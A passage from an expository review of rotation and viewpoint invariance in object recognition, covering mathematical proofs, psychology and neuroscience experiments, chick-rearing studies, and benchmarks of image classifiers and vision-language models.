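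The models' vision encoders retain information about rotation. Linear classifiers given the encoders' outputs for both images identified the angle, out of nine possibilities, with 78 to 93 percent accuracy. Qiu and colleagues then trained the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe sketches, without showing it any examples of rotation or changing its vision part. After this training, the model accepted 82 percent of rotated sketches as matches, up from 13 percent, and still rejected all pairs of different sketches.

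Errors on unfamiliar characters still probably reflect a real failure to recognise shapes. Gemini's accuracy on Omniglot stayed between 73 and 77 percent when the question was reworded, and worked examples did not help it on Malayalam. Reluctance to report a transformation also does not easily explain the errors on resized characters, because the question about them asked only whether the characters were the same. Nine people who took a shortened version of the rotation test, with 60 pairs from five scripts, made no mistakes and averaged less than three seconds per pair.

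The answer key may occasionally be wrong. In Braille, the letters d, f, h and j are quarter turns of the same three-dot corner, so a turned d can be identical to a turned f. For such a pair, "yes" would be the right answer but would count as an error under the key. This can affect only a few pairs, and the effect is in the opposite direction to the models' usual error.

Two later studies found a similar gap between recognising a turned image and reasoning about the turn. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026) used 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning can change when they are turned upside down. The models had trouble predicting what a picture would show after a half turn, and did little better than chance at picking out the turned version from four candidates. According to the paper, failure to recognise turned images does not fully explain these results.

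*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models on objects rotated in depth, about a vertical axis. GPT-5.4 was 97.9 percent accurate at judging whether an object had turned, but 40.3 percent accurate at judging whether the turn was less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees. People scored 93.3 percent on the second task, and guessing would score 33.3 percent.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the ones these studies tested, so the scores do not show the limits of the best systems at the end of 2026.

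## Rotation in depth

As the two mugs described earlier showed, the view of an object after rotation in depth cannot be worked out from the original image alone, because it also depends on how far away each part of the object is and on what its hidden sides look like.

Suppose the viewer stands so far away that perspective hardly matters. A point on the object at (x, y, z), where z is its depth, then appears in the image at (x, y). If the object turns by an angle θ about a vertical axis, the point appears at

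x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ, with y′ = y.

The formula for rotation in the picture plane, x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, uses only the image coordinates x and y. The formula for rotation in depth also needs z, the depth of the point, which the image does not record. In a front view of a head, for example, the tip of the nose may lie directly above the chin and 3 cm in front of it. When the head turns 30 degrees, the two points move 1.5 cm apart sideways (3 × sin 30°). When a life-size photograph of the head turns by the same angle, the two points stay in line, although the photograph and the head look the same from the front.

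Turning the head also brings an ear into view, and a viewer can guess what it looks like only from having seen other heads. As this extra difficulty would suggest, view tolerance in IT cortex is weaker and arises later than size tolerance.

### No measurement works for every object

A view invariant is a quantity that a program can calculate from a single image and that is the same for all views of an object but differs between objects. Around 1990, three groups independently proved that no such quantity exists for objects in general. Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, proved this for any number of points in space, whether the images have full perspective, a common approximation to it, or no perspective.

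Clemens and Jacobs (1991), in *Space and time bounds on indexing 3D models from 2D images*, reached the same conclusion for programs that recognize objects with a look-up table. These programs store each known object under quantities measured from images, then look up the same quantities measured from a new image. Clemens and Jacobs proved that each object fills a two-dimensional surface in the table, even if the measurements are exact, whereas a view invariant would need only one entry per object. The two dimensions correspond to the viewing direction, which takes two numbers to specify, like latitude and longitude. In steps of 10 degrees, each object needs 36 × 18 = 648 entries.

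The proof by Moses and Ullman, in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, is short enough to give here. Take any two objects made of three points each, and turn one into the other by replacing one point at a time:

(p₁, p₂, p₃) → (q₁, p₂, p₃) → (q₁, q₂, p₃) → (q₁, q₂, q₃)

Neighbours in this chain differ in one point. Someone who looks along the line through p₁ and q₁ sees both points at the same place, so the first two objects produce the same image from that direction. An invariant has a single value for all views of an object, so two objects that share an image must have the same value. This holds for every link, so the objects at the two ends of the chain also have the same value. Objects with different numbers of points can join the chain too, since two points in line with the eye appear as one. The invariant therefore has the same value for every object and cannot be used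 to distinguish them.

Moses and Ullman also showed that a recogniser still cannot distinguish any objects if it is allowed to be wrong about each one from up to about 14 percent of viewing directions, provided that similar objects fail from similar directions. Adding the brightness of each point does not help, and neither does limiting the recogniser to objects that are all close to one prototype.

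Some special kinds of object do have view invariants. *Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* argues that people often misread the general proofs as ruling these out, and derives invariants for the corners of polyhedra and for objects with mirror symmetry. Moses and Ullman derive one for the symmetrical case without perspective. If an object has a pair of matching points at (x, y, z) and (−x, y, z), turning it and resizing it by a factor s puts the two points a horizontal distance of 2sxr apart in the image, where r depends only on the rotation. The ratio of the distances for two such pairs is therefore the same from every viewpoint. For example, if the outer corners of the eyes are 9 cm apart and the corners of the mouth 5 cm, a turn of 60 degrees halves both distances in the image, to 4.5 and 2.5 cm, and the ratio stays at 1.8.

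A view invariant for symmetrical objects can use only these ratios, so two faces with the same ratios but noses of different lengths would get the same value. Computing the ratios also requires both points of each pair to be visible, and the program must identify which points match.

The proofs concern recognisers that apply one fixed formula to all objects. They do not rule out a system that has learned something about the particular objects it must recognise. The next question is how much such a system has to learn.

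### Building new views from stored ones

A system can get by without a three-dimensional model. Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, showed that it can often calculate new views of a rigid object from a few stored ones. Suppose it has stored one view at 0 degrees and another after a turn of α about the vertical axis. If a point appears at x₁ in one and x₂ in the other, then after a turn of θ it appears at

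x′ = a x₁ + b x₂, where a = sin(α − θ)/sin α and b = sin θ/sin α.

The numbers a and b are the same for every point on the object. With stored views at 0 and 30 degrees and a new view at 60 degrees, a is −1 and b is 1.73. The table shows three points on one object.

| Point | Depth z | Stored view, 0° | Stored view, 30° | Actual position at 60° | −1 × first view + 1.73 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
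| P | 1 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Q | 2 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| R | −2 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The system does not need to know the angle or use the depths, because the difference between the stored views already contains the depths. It can solve for a and b from the positions of P and Q in the new image, then compare the predicted position of R with the actual one. If R is at −1 instead of the predicted −1.73, the image shows something else. Finally, the system checks that a² + b² + 2ab cos α = 1, to make sure that the object has rotated and not stretched.

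Three stored views are enough to recognize an object after rotation about any axis, together with changes of position and size. Basri and Ullman's *Linear Operator for Object Recognition* adds that a single-layer neural network can do the matching. The network multiplies the list of point positions by fixed weights, and every view of the right object produces a multiple of one stored pattern. It thus applies a simple rule, learned from a few poses, that holds for all the others. The argument for invariance supports this narrower requirement.

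The method assumes that the same points are visible in every view, so an object with a front and a back needs several sets of stored views. For objects with smooth surfaces, such as an egg, the outline moves across the surface as the object turns, so the predictions are only approximate. The most serious difficulty is that the system must match each point in the new image to the corresponding point in the stored ones. Basri and Ullman call this a difficult task and leave it for future research.

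They compare their method with a network by Poggio and Edelman that measures how similar a new image is to each stored view and adds up the results. For a bent wire that never hides any part of itself, their method needs three views and the network needs about sixty. *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition* (2007) concludes, however, that an observer who only compares an image with stored flat views can make as few errors as one who builds a full three-dimensional model.

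### Geons

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations of how people recognise an object from a new angle. In 1987, Irving Biederman suggested that people break an object into simple solid parts, such as bricks, cylinders, cones and wedges. He called these parts geons and thought that about 36 were enough. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side, and a bucket has the tube over the top instead.

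On this theory, people can identify geons from most directions because they rely on properties of edges that stay the same when the viewpoint changes. A straight edge looks straight from any direction, and edges that meet at a corner still meet. A curved edge can look straight, but only from unusual directions. Biederman therefore predicted that rotating an object does not make it harder to recognize as long as the same geons stay in view.

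This does not contradict the proofs, because geons describe shape only coarsely. They distinguish a mug from a bucket, but not one mug from another with slightly different curves. Moses and Ullman also regard view-invariant features such as parallel lines as compatible with their result.

### Stored views

The other explanation is that people remember an object as a collection of views and recognise a new image by its similarity to one or more of them. If so, recognition should get worse as the object turns away from the views a person has seen.

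In 1992, Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman tested how well people recognise unfamiliar shapes, including bent wires, from new directions. People first learned each shape from two views 75 degrees apart. They then made the fewest errors on views between those two, more on views further round the same axis and the most on views rotated about a different axis. If they had stored a complete three-dimensional model of each shape, they would have done equally well in all three cases. The results are also evidence against the idea that human vision combines stored views by Ullman and Basri's exact linear formula, which works as well beyond the stored views as between them.

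Michael Tarr found a similar pattern in 1995 with shapes built from blocks. After practice at several angles, people were about equally fast at all of them. At new angles, they took longer the further the angle was from the nearest practised one.

### Which experiments favour which account

Experiments on everyday objects favour the geon theory. In 1993, Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein found that seeing an object once helped people to name it later, and helped almost as much when they saw it from another side, if the same parts were visible. Experiments with familiar objects are not conclusive, because most people have already seen a chair, for example, from many sides. Biederman and Gerhardstein also found that rotation had little effect when people classified unfamiliar objects made of distinctive parts.

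The wire and block objects used in experiments that support stored views lack distinctive parts. Two bent wires consist of the same kind of segment joined at different angles, so Biederman's theory does not predict that people will recognise them easily from new directions. Biederman and the supporters of stored views were largely testing different tasks.

In 1997, Tarr, Bülthoff and others tested chains with no distinctive parts, one, three or five. Rotation had little effect on recognition when the chain had one distinctive part, as Biederman would expect, but a considerable effect when it had three or five. One distinctive part is enough to identify a chain, but when chains share several parts, people have to notice their order. A year later, Tarr and others reported that people were slower to recognise even single geons after rotation. Both results are hard to reconcile with the strict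 form of Biederman's theory, in which the arrangement of parts is as independent of viewpoint as the parts themselves.

The two accounts combine fairly easily if the stored views contain parts as well as outlines. A cylinder with a tube on its side looks much the same over a wide range of directions, so one stored view of a mug would cover all of them. Telling apart two wires that differ by a few degrees at one joint would take many stored views. How much rotation impairs recognition would then depend on how different the competing objects are, and most of the experiments fit this. *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Okamura, Fukano and colleagues, 2025) describes the behavioural evidence in the same terms. An object with a distinctive, prominent feature can be recognised from new angles, but recognising one of several similar objects from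 new angles requires further learning.

A combined theory is harder to refute, however, because its proponents can explain almost any drop in performance with rotation by changing what counts as a feature. It is testable only if they specify the features in advance.

### Neurons tuned to views

In 1995, Nikos Logothetis, Jon Pauls and Tomaso Poggio reported recordings from the IT cortex of monkeys they had trained to recognise wire shapes. Most neurons selective for one of these shapes responded best to a particular view of it, and their responses fell off gradually as the shape rotated away from that view. A few responded to the shape from every direction.

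The few neurons that respond to every view could get their tolerance by pooling the responses of the many that prefer one view. If a neuron prefers the view at 0 degrees and responds well up to 30 degrees on either side, six such neurons with evenly spaced preferences cover a full turn about one axis. Another neuron that takes the largest of their responses will respond at every angle. This is pooling again, but over stored views instead of shifted copies of a detector. The recordings fit this scheme but do not prove that the brain is wired this way. They also come from monkeys that had practised for months on wire shapes, the kind that most needs separate views.

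Okamura and colleagues compared two parts of IT cortex, the anterior area TE and the posterior area TEO, which supplies much of TE's input. They made sets of four similar objects by deforming a prototype and showed each object at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Two monkeys spent 20 to 30 days learning which views belonged to the same object in some sets, and a day or two just becoming familiar with the separate images in other sets.

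The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the neurons' responses at one angle to tell one object from the other three, and tested it at another angle. With responses from TE, it did better than chance after turns of 30, 60 and 90 degrees for objects whose views the monkeys had learned to link, but only after 30 degrees for the merely familiar ones. With responses from TEO, it did better than chance only after 30 degrees for both kinds of object. For views of linked objects 30 degrees apart, the information was reliable in TE from about 130 milliseconds after the image appeared, but in TEO only from about 310 milliseconds.

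These effects are small. Okamura and colleagues measured performance by d′, which compares how often the classifier correctly accepts an object with how often it wrongly accepts another, and is zero at chance. For linked objects in TE, d′ was 2.53 when the angle stayed the same and about 0.28 after a turn of 30 degrees. If the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often, it accepts the right object about 90 percent of the time and a wrong one about 10 percent at the same angle, compared with about 56 and 44 percent after the turn. The result at 90 degrees appeared only when the researchers combined the data from both monkeys, and the results at 60 degrees differed between the two animals. The comparison supports a gain in view tolerance from TEO to TE at 30 degrees, but it is weak evidence for a gain at larger angles.

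Learning to link the views may not be essential either. Okamura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which monkeys learned only to tell similar objects apart at each of several angles, and could then recognise them across rotations of up to 60 degrees.

### Objects in unusual poses

Neural networks trained on photographs have the same difficulty with new sides of an object, and for a similar reason, because photographs rarely show some sides, such as the underside of a fire engine. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 objects in many orientations and tested 38 networks. Accuracy fell by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points compared with upright objects, and it was lowest after a turn of 90 degrees. The best network, a CNN called Noisy Student EfficientNet, had trained on 300 million images, including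 rotated copies. These copies made it very robust when the whole image turned, but less so when the object turned in depth. Data augmentation cannot easily produce rotations in depth, because a photograph does not show the object's other side.

The average loss was smaller, about 5 points, on real photographs of everyday objects that people had filmed while walking around them. Such pictures do not usually show objects from below, which may partly explain the difference.

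*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) added human participants. They chose between two names for each of 147 images of 51 objects, so guessing would score 50 percent. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask. All of them later saw the same images again for as long as they liked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

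| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

People recognised rotated objects as accurately as upright ones when they had enough time to look. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly on rotated objects as the image classifiers, although they could still recognise most upright objects.

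### The bias in the choice of images

Ollikka and colleagues used EfficientNet to choose the rotated images. They gave it 180 random rotations of each object and picked one that it recognised and one that it got wrong. It recognised six objects in every rotation, so the set had 51 images that it recognised and 45 that it did not. For each image it got wrong, its mistaken answer became the alternative name in the test. EfficientNet was not in the comparison, but networks trained on similar photographs tend to make similar mistakes, so nearly half of the rotated images were likely to cause errors in other networks too.

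The researchers checked for this by looking only at the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised. People were nearly perfect on these, the five classifiers averaged 80.0 percent and SWAG scored 82 percent. On the images that EfficientNet had failed to recognise, the classifiers averaged 54.2 percent, little better than guessing. The bias therefore explains only part of the gap.

The check may be biased in the opposite direction, since images that one network recognises are likely to be easier for others. A fairer figure for random rotations lies between the two. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet fails on 14.5 percent of random poses. Weighting the two kinds of image accordingly gives the classifiers an average of about 76 percent (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2), against 67 percent in the published comparison. This estimate is rough, because the 14.5 percent comes from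 the earlier study, which used different objects. At 76 percent, the classifiers would still be more than 20 points behind people with unlimited time.

The results for vision-language models are harder to interpret. Like people, these models could reconsider the image in light of the two names, whereas the classifiers could not. Gemini may also have seen the objects before, because their three-dimensional models were available online. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8 percent on rotated objects, below chance, but the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong, so refusals to choose may have lowered its score.

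All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores don't describe current models. Newer models still make mistakes about rotation in depth. For example, GPT-5.4 made mistakes in judging how far an object had turned in the test described earlier.

### Different mistakes at the same score

People with 40 milliseconds and image classifiers had similar scores, which might suggest that they process images in a similar way. To test this, Ollikka and colleagues compared their mistakes using error consistency,

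κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their scores. Two viewers who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on 58 percent of images by chance (0.49 + 0.09). If they actually agree on 79 percent, κ is 0.5.

The classifiers' mistakes agreed significantly more with one another's than with people's. All five classifiers mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. People often failed to recognise a jellyfish whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks identified it. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry rely on overall structure and networks on details. This interpretation rests on a few striking images, and they note that a proper test would have to vary the objects'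 texture separately from their structure.

Comparisons of this kind also depend on how long people get to look. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) showed people objects that varied in size, position and rotation for 25 milliseconds, followed by a mask. At the highest level of variation, a very deep CNN outperformed the people. The result might well have been different if they had had unlimited viewing time.

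### What current networks encode about viewpoint

Recognising an object from a new side is a different ability from knowing which side is in view. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) measured the latter in 31 pretrained image networks. For each of 125 objects, they rendered 162 views at known orientations. They then gave each network another image of the object and ranked the views by how closely their patches matched those of the image. A network that encodes pose should rank views from nearby directions highest.

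The score is highest when the top five views are the ones closest in orientation to the true pose. Each view gets 1 − d/180, where d is the angle in degrees between its orientation and the true pose, so a view 18 degrees off gets 0.9 and one 90 degrees off gets 0.5. The researchers give more weight to the higher-ranked views and divide by the best possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

When the new image was also a rendering, the average score was 0.91, and about 8 percent of the top five views were more than 90 degrees off. With real photographs, the score fell to 0.63 and the share of views that far off rose to 44 percent. The networks had learned a good deal about pose without being trained on it, but lighting, background and objects in front made much of this information hard to recover.

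The location of this information in the networks agrees with the mental-rotation results. For 22 of the 31 networks, the score for renderings peaked a little before the middle layer, and the final layer was almost never the best. For photographs, the peak came in later layers. Yeasmin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which middle layers hold the most precise information about pose, while later layers are less affected by differences in appearance.

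Larger networks did not always do better. On photographs, the smallest DINOv3, with 21 million weights, scored 0.777, and the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771. The difference is too small to be meaningful, so fifty times as many weights brought no benefit. The kind of training mattered more. From renderings to photographs, the score fell by 21 percent for DINOv2 and by 40 percent for DeiT III, a family trained on category labels.

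The errors mostly preserved the structure of the pose space. Adjusting each view's score slightly towards its neighbours' scores improved the ranking for 97 percent of network-object combinations with renderings and 73 percent with photographs. With photographs of heavily occluded objects, it worsened the ranking in 41 percent of cases.

PoseBench tests only pose, because the program is given the object's identity and an image cropped around it. A high score therefore does not mean that a network would recognise an unfamiliar object from behind. But the method resembles the stored-view account of human vision in that it compares a new image with a collection of known views. It shows that the features of current networks could support such a comparison, at least when the image is clean.

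### Why people need more time

People's accuracy on rotated objects was 69.8 percent after 40 milliseconds of viewing, 88.4 percent after 150 milliseconds, and 98.9 percent with unlimited time, when they took about two seconds on average. Most image classifiers process every image in a fixed number of steps, so they cannot benefit from longer viewing. People may improve with time because of recurrent processing, in which signals return from later visual areas to earlier ones, or circulate within an area, after the first pass through the visual pathway. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the mask interrupts these signals when it appears after 40 milliseconds.

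Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, measured how such an interruption changes brain activity. They recorded EEG or took brain scans while people viewed photographs of 24 everyday objects, each followed by a mask after a gap of 17 or 600 milliseconds. An early mask is thought to disrupt returning signals but spare the first pass, so the difference between the two conditions should show what the returning signals contribute.

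A classifier could identify the objects from the EEG in both conditions, starting about 70 milliseconds after the image appeared. From about 110 milliseconds, it did better when the mask came late. The patterns of activity also differed between the conditions, as a classifier trained in one did much worse in the other from about 120 milliseconds, with the greatest loss at about 200. In a brain area that responds to objects, returning signals shifted the activity from resembling the middle layers of a CNN towards resembling its later layers.

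The largest effect came close to the time, nearly 200 milliseconds, at which Moerel and colleagues found a peak in information that tolerates rotation in the picture plane. But Xie and colleagues did not rotate their objects, so their experiment shows only that returning signals reshape object representations at about the right time, not that people need these signals to recognise an object from an unusual side. An experiment that combined early and late masks with objects turned in depth would test this directly.

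People may also need longer to collect enough evidence from an unfamiliar view, and returning signals could be one way for the brain to collect it. With unlimited time, they can also move their eyes to look at one part of the object after another. Ollikka and colleagues point out that interactions with areas outside the visual system, including those that control eye movements, probably begin at 150 milliseconds or later. Eye movements could therefore explain some of the final 10 points of improvement, but not the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

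## Built-in and learned invariance

Several theories of vision hold that animals learn to tolerate changes in position, size and rotation by linking images that follow one another in time. Someone who turns a mug in their hand has a strong hint that the front and back belong to the same object, because objects rarely turn into other objects from one moment to the next. The alternative is that the wiring of the visual system provides this tolerance before any experience.

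### Linking images that follow one another

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls and colleagues built the idea into a model of the primate visual pathway called VisNet. Ordinary associative learning strengthens a connection when its input and the receiving neuron are active together. VisNet's trace rule uses a running average of the neuron's recent responses instead of its response at that moment. In the form that *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* gives,

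δwⱼ = α ȳ(τ) xⱼ, where ȳ(τ) = (1 − η) y(τ) + η ȳ(τ − 1).

Here xⱼ is the activity of input j, δwⱼ is the change in its connection strength, y(τ) is the neuron's response at time step τ, ȳ(τ) is the running average of that response, called the trace, and α is the learning rate. η sets how much the trace depends on past responses. The best value of η depends on how many views each object has, and is typically about 0.8.

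Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to a mug on the left of the visual field and with 0 to the same mug on the right. The mug stays on the left for five time steps, and the trace climbs from 0.2 to 0.67. Then the eyes move, which puts the mug on the right. The neuron stops responding, but its trace is still 0.54 at the next step and 0.22 four steps later. The inputs that carry the right-hand image are active during these five steps, so their connections grow by a total of 1.81α, compared with 2.31α for the left-hand image. With η at 0, they would not grow. After enough repetitions, the neuron responds to the mug on either side.

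If a kettle then appears for five steps, its inputs gain 0.59α from what remains of the mug's trace. This does little harm as long as a view of the mug is followed by another view of the mug more often than by any other particular object. VisNet also limits such errors through inhibition between neurons. This leaves only about 1 percent of each layer active, so different objects tend to activate different neurons.

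VisNet starts with a good deal of structure. It has four layers, each neuron receives connections from a limited region of the layer below, and the inputs are edge detectors like those in V1. The first layer learns without a trace, so its neurons become tuned to particular arrangements of edges before any tolerance develops. Otherwise the model could confuse a T with an L, the same problem that led Fukushima to pool in small steps. But the wiring does not specify shifts, enlargements or rotations, and no program copies weights between neurons, as one does in the neocognitron. Because the trace rule links whatever images arrive in sequence, it can also link the front of an object to its back, which no transformation of the image alone could do.

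*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes a learning rule that keeps a neuron's response steady from moment to moment but varied over longer periods. A rule that favoured only slow change would have a useless solution, in which the neuron responds the same way to everything.

VisNet models have mostly stayed small. In *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition*, Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2025) used a simplified version with 32 by 32 pixel images, and they consider the associative rule limited in accuracy and scalability. VisNet therefore shows that an associative rule can produce invariance, but not that it is enough for natural scenes.

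### Swapping objects during an eye movement

If the visual system links successive images, an experimenter should be able to teach it a false link by swapping one object for another during an eye movement, when people see almost nothing. Cox, Meier, Oertelt and DiCarlo tried this in a 2005 experiment, reprinted in Cox's *Reverse Engineering Object Recognition* (2007).

Participants looked at a dot until an unfamiliar object appeared 6 degrees to its left or right, then moved their eyes to the object. On some trials, a computer replaced the object with a similar one during the eye movement. For each person, one pair of objects swapped only on the left, another only on the right, and a third never swapped. No participant reported noticing anything odd.

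Afterwards, participants looked at the dot while one object appeared to the side for 150 milliseconds, followed by the same object or its partner at the centre of gaze, and judged whether the two were the same. They confused the objects in a pair more often across positions where the pair had been swapped than across positions where it had not. Twelve people showed the effect after 240 to 400 swapped trials over two days, and another twelve showed it after 120 to 180 in one session. The effect was not large, and the objects in each pair were very similar.

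Twelve other people kept their eyes still while the computer replayed the same images with the same timing, and they showed no significant effect. Cox and colleagues suggested that the eye movement itself may be necessary. However, a test of twelve people could easily miss a small effect, and later recordings from monkeys suggest that eye movement isn't necessary.

Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, recorded from single neurons in IT cortex while monkeys looked freely at objects that appeared above or below their gaze. At one of the two positions, the researchers consistently swapped the neuron's preferred object for a less preferred one during the eye movement. Objects at the other position did not change, which provided a control for each neuron. The neurons' preference weakened at the swap position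 and sometimes reversed. MIT News described a neuron that preferred sailboats to teacups at every position, then came to prefer teacups, but only at the position where sailboats had turned into them. The change took one or two hours and grew with exposure, and the monkeys received no feedback about the objects.

Two years later, Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, found a change of similar magnitude in size tolerance, even when the monkeys kept their eyes still. Natural sequences could build new tolerance as well as break existing tolerance. People's behaviour seems to change as such neurons do. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, human participants were given four blocks of 400 altered exposures in about two hours, and a model based on the plasticity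 of IT neurons largely predicted the direction, size and timing of the changes in their performance.

These experiments are strong evidence that the adult brain keeps adjusting its tolerance in response to what it sees, but weaker evidence about where the tolerance came from. An animal born with position tolerance could still revise it when what it saw no longer matched its expectations, just as people born with two working eyes adapt to prism glasses. The monkeys' neurons also had connections from both positions before the experiment started, so learning could modify those. Testing whether the tolerance is innate requires an animal with no earlier visual experience.

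### Chicks raised with one object

Newly hatched chicks suit this purpose because they can walk and feed themselves from the first day, so an experimenter can control everything they see. They also imprint: they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. Experimenters can use this preference to test recognition without training the chicks.

In a 2013 experiment, chicks spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, most of them recognised it from new viewpoints. Wood and Wood (2015) made the task much harder in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*. They incubated the eggs in darkness, then showed each of ten chicks only three images of one object, at angles 15 degrees apart. The images alternated once a second.

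During the second week, one wall showed the object familiar to the chick and the opposite wall showed an unfamiliar object. The familiar object appeared at angles of up to 60 degrees in each direction, including from above and below. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the frontal angles from which the chick had seen the familiar one. A chick that compared images pixel by pixel would therefore tend to walk to the wrong wall. Over 189 trials per chick, the chicks spent more time near the familiar object in 59 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

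The figure is low for a recognition score, but it measures where a chick chose to stand, and a chick that recognises its object may still wander off. The main qualification is that the chicks' visual input was more varied than three images suggests. The chamber was 66 centimetres long, so a chick that crossed it saw the object's image grow or shrink several-fold and move across the retina. The chicks therefore had ample opportunity to learn to tolerate changes in size and position, but they never saw the object's other sides.

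Wood and Wood's result limits what experience can explain. In the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, a learner can recognise a new object from new angles because it has watched other objects turn. These chicks had never seen another object, so their ability to recognise the object from views well outside the 30-degree range they had seen must have come from the way their brains develop and learn.

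That inborn part may be quite general. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes networks trained on simulated views from inside a chick's chamber. CNNs and transformers both learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. Networks that learned by linking successive images also succeeded and failed at much the same viewpoints as the chicks. A network with no built-in knowledge of rotation in depth can therefore do as well as a chick, given the same surroundings and this learning rule. The task does not require a specialised inborn mechanism, though chicks may still have one.

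The inborn part of invariance also depends on suitable input. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects, even when they had grown up watching the drawing rotate through 360 degrees.

### Carrying a learned invariance to new objects

Engineers can decide exactly what a network has before training. They can build a transformation into its architecture, as group convolution does for quarter turns, or rely on data augmentation instead. Architectural invariance holds for every input, including shapes that were not in the training data. Training only encourages invariance on the training images, so learned invariance needs to be tested on new shapes.

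Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, taught a range of CNNs to recognise objects at one location and tested them at others. Only one of the architectures, DenseNet-121, was invariant by design. In the final layers of a network like VGG-16, an object that appears only on the left trains the left-hand weights to respond to it, but not the right-hand ones.

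All the networks could learn invariance, however. After training on ImageNet, they recognised new objects in places where they had not seen them. Much simpler image sets sometimes worked too, provided that every training item had appeared all over the canvas. The networks had acquired intrinsic invariance through experience with other shapes, much as Han and colleagues suggested that people might. This invariance was fragile, since further training on a new task could destroy it. It was also coarse, because a network that recognises an object on the other side of the image may still show the small instabilities that one-pixel shifts reveal.

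*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) extended the approach to size, rotation, viewpoint and lighting. Standard CNNs trained on transformed views of as few as 50 synthetic objects from ten categories became strongly invariant for categories they had never seen and for photographs of real objects. Training networks to judge whether two images showed the same object also produced invariance, without category labels. Of the engineering methods, this is probably the closest to what an animal could do, because successive images of an object naturally provide matching pairs.

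### Averaging during training and averaging in use

Adly compared built-in and learned invariance on the ring of alternating petals described earlier, where the right answer stays the same under n rotations. One network had the invariance built in, since it processed all n rotated copies of a point and averaged its outputs. Another had the same layers and was trained on the same n copies, but saw each point only once at test time. The table shows how many training examples each needed to reach 80 percent accuracy in a repeat of the main experiment.

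| Number of petals | Built-in averaging | Rotated copies in training only | Rotated copies in training, averaging at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | not reached | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | not reached | 100 |
| 12 | 1,600 | not reached | 1,600 |

In the main experiment, the network without test-time averaging already failed at three petals, even with 6,400 examples. When it also averaged its outputs over the rotated copies at test time, its scores matched the built-in network's to the last digit in all 245 pairs of runs.

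The way the second network trained explains much of its poor result, so the comparison is weaker evidence against data augmentation than it appears. Adly's program averaged the network's outputs for the n copies before scoring them. Suppose a positive output means "petal" and the four copies of a point in a petal give 5, −1, −1 and −1. The average is 0.5, so training counts the answer as correct, although three of the four outputs are wrong. This training does not require the network to classify each copy correctly, but at test time it receives only one copy. Ordinary augmentation scores every copy separately and would penalise those three errors.

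The scores of a plain network support this reading. Trained without rotated copies, the network reached the target for 12 petals with 6,400 examples in the main experiment. If the copies had merely added training data, they should not have made the network worse. The same reading explains the exact match in the last column, because a network that averages in both training and use performs the same computation as the built-in one. The two would not match if the built-in network were group-convolutional, because such a network keeps track of orientation inside its layers and not just at the output. Adly's experiment is therefore good evidence that averaging at test time matters, but it provides little evidence about augmentation as engineers usually practise it.

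### What a small transformer learns from a few copies

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ordinary augmentation to train small transformers to classify point clouds. A point cloud is a list of points in space that outline an object such as a chair. Each network had two layers and no position codes, since every point already comes with its coordinates. The researchers varied the number of transformed copies of each object and measured both accuracy and how much the network's answer changed when the object was transformed.

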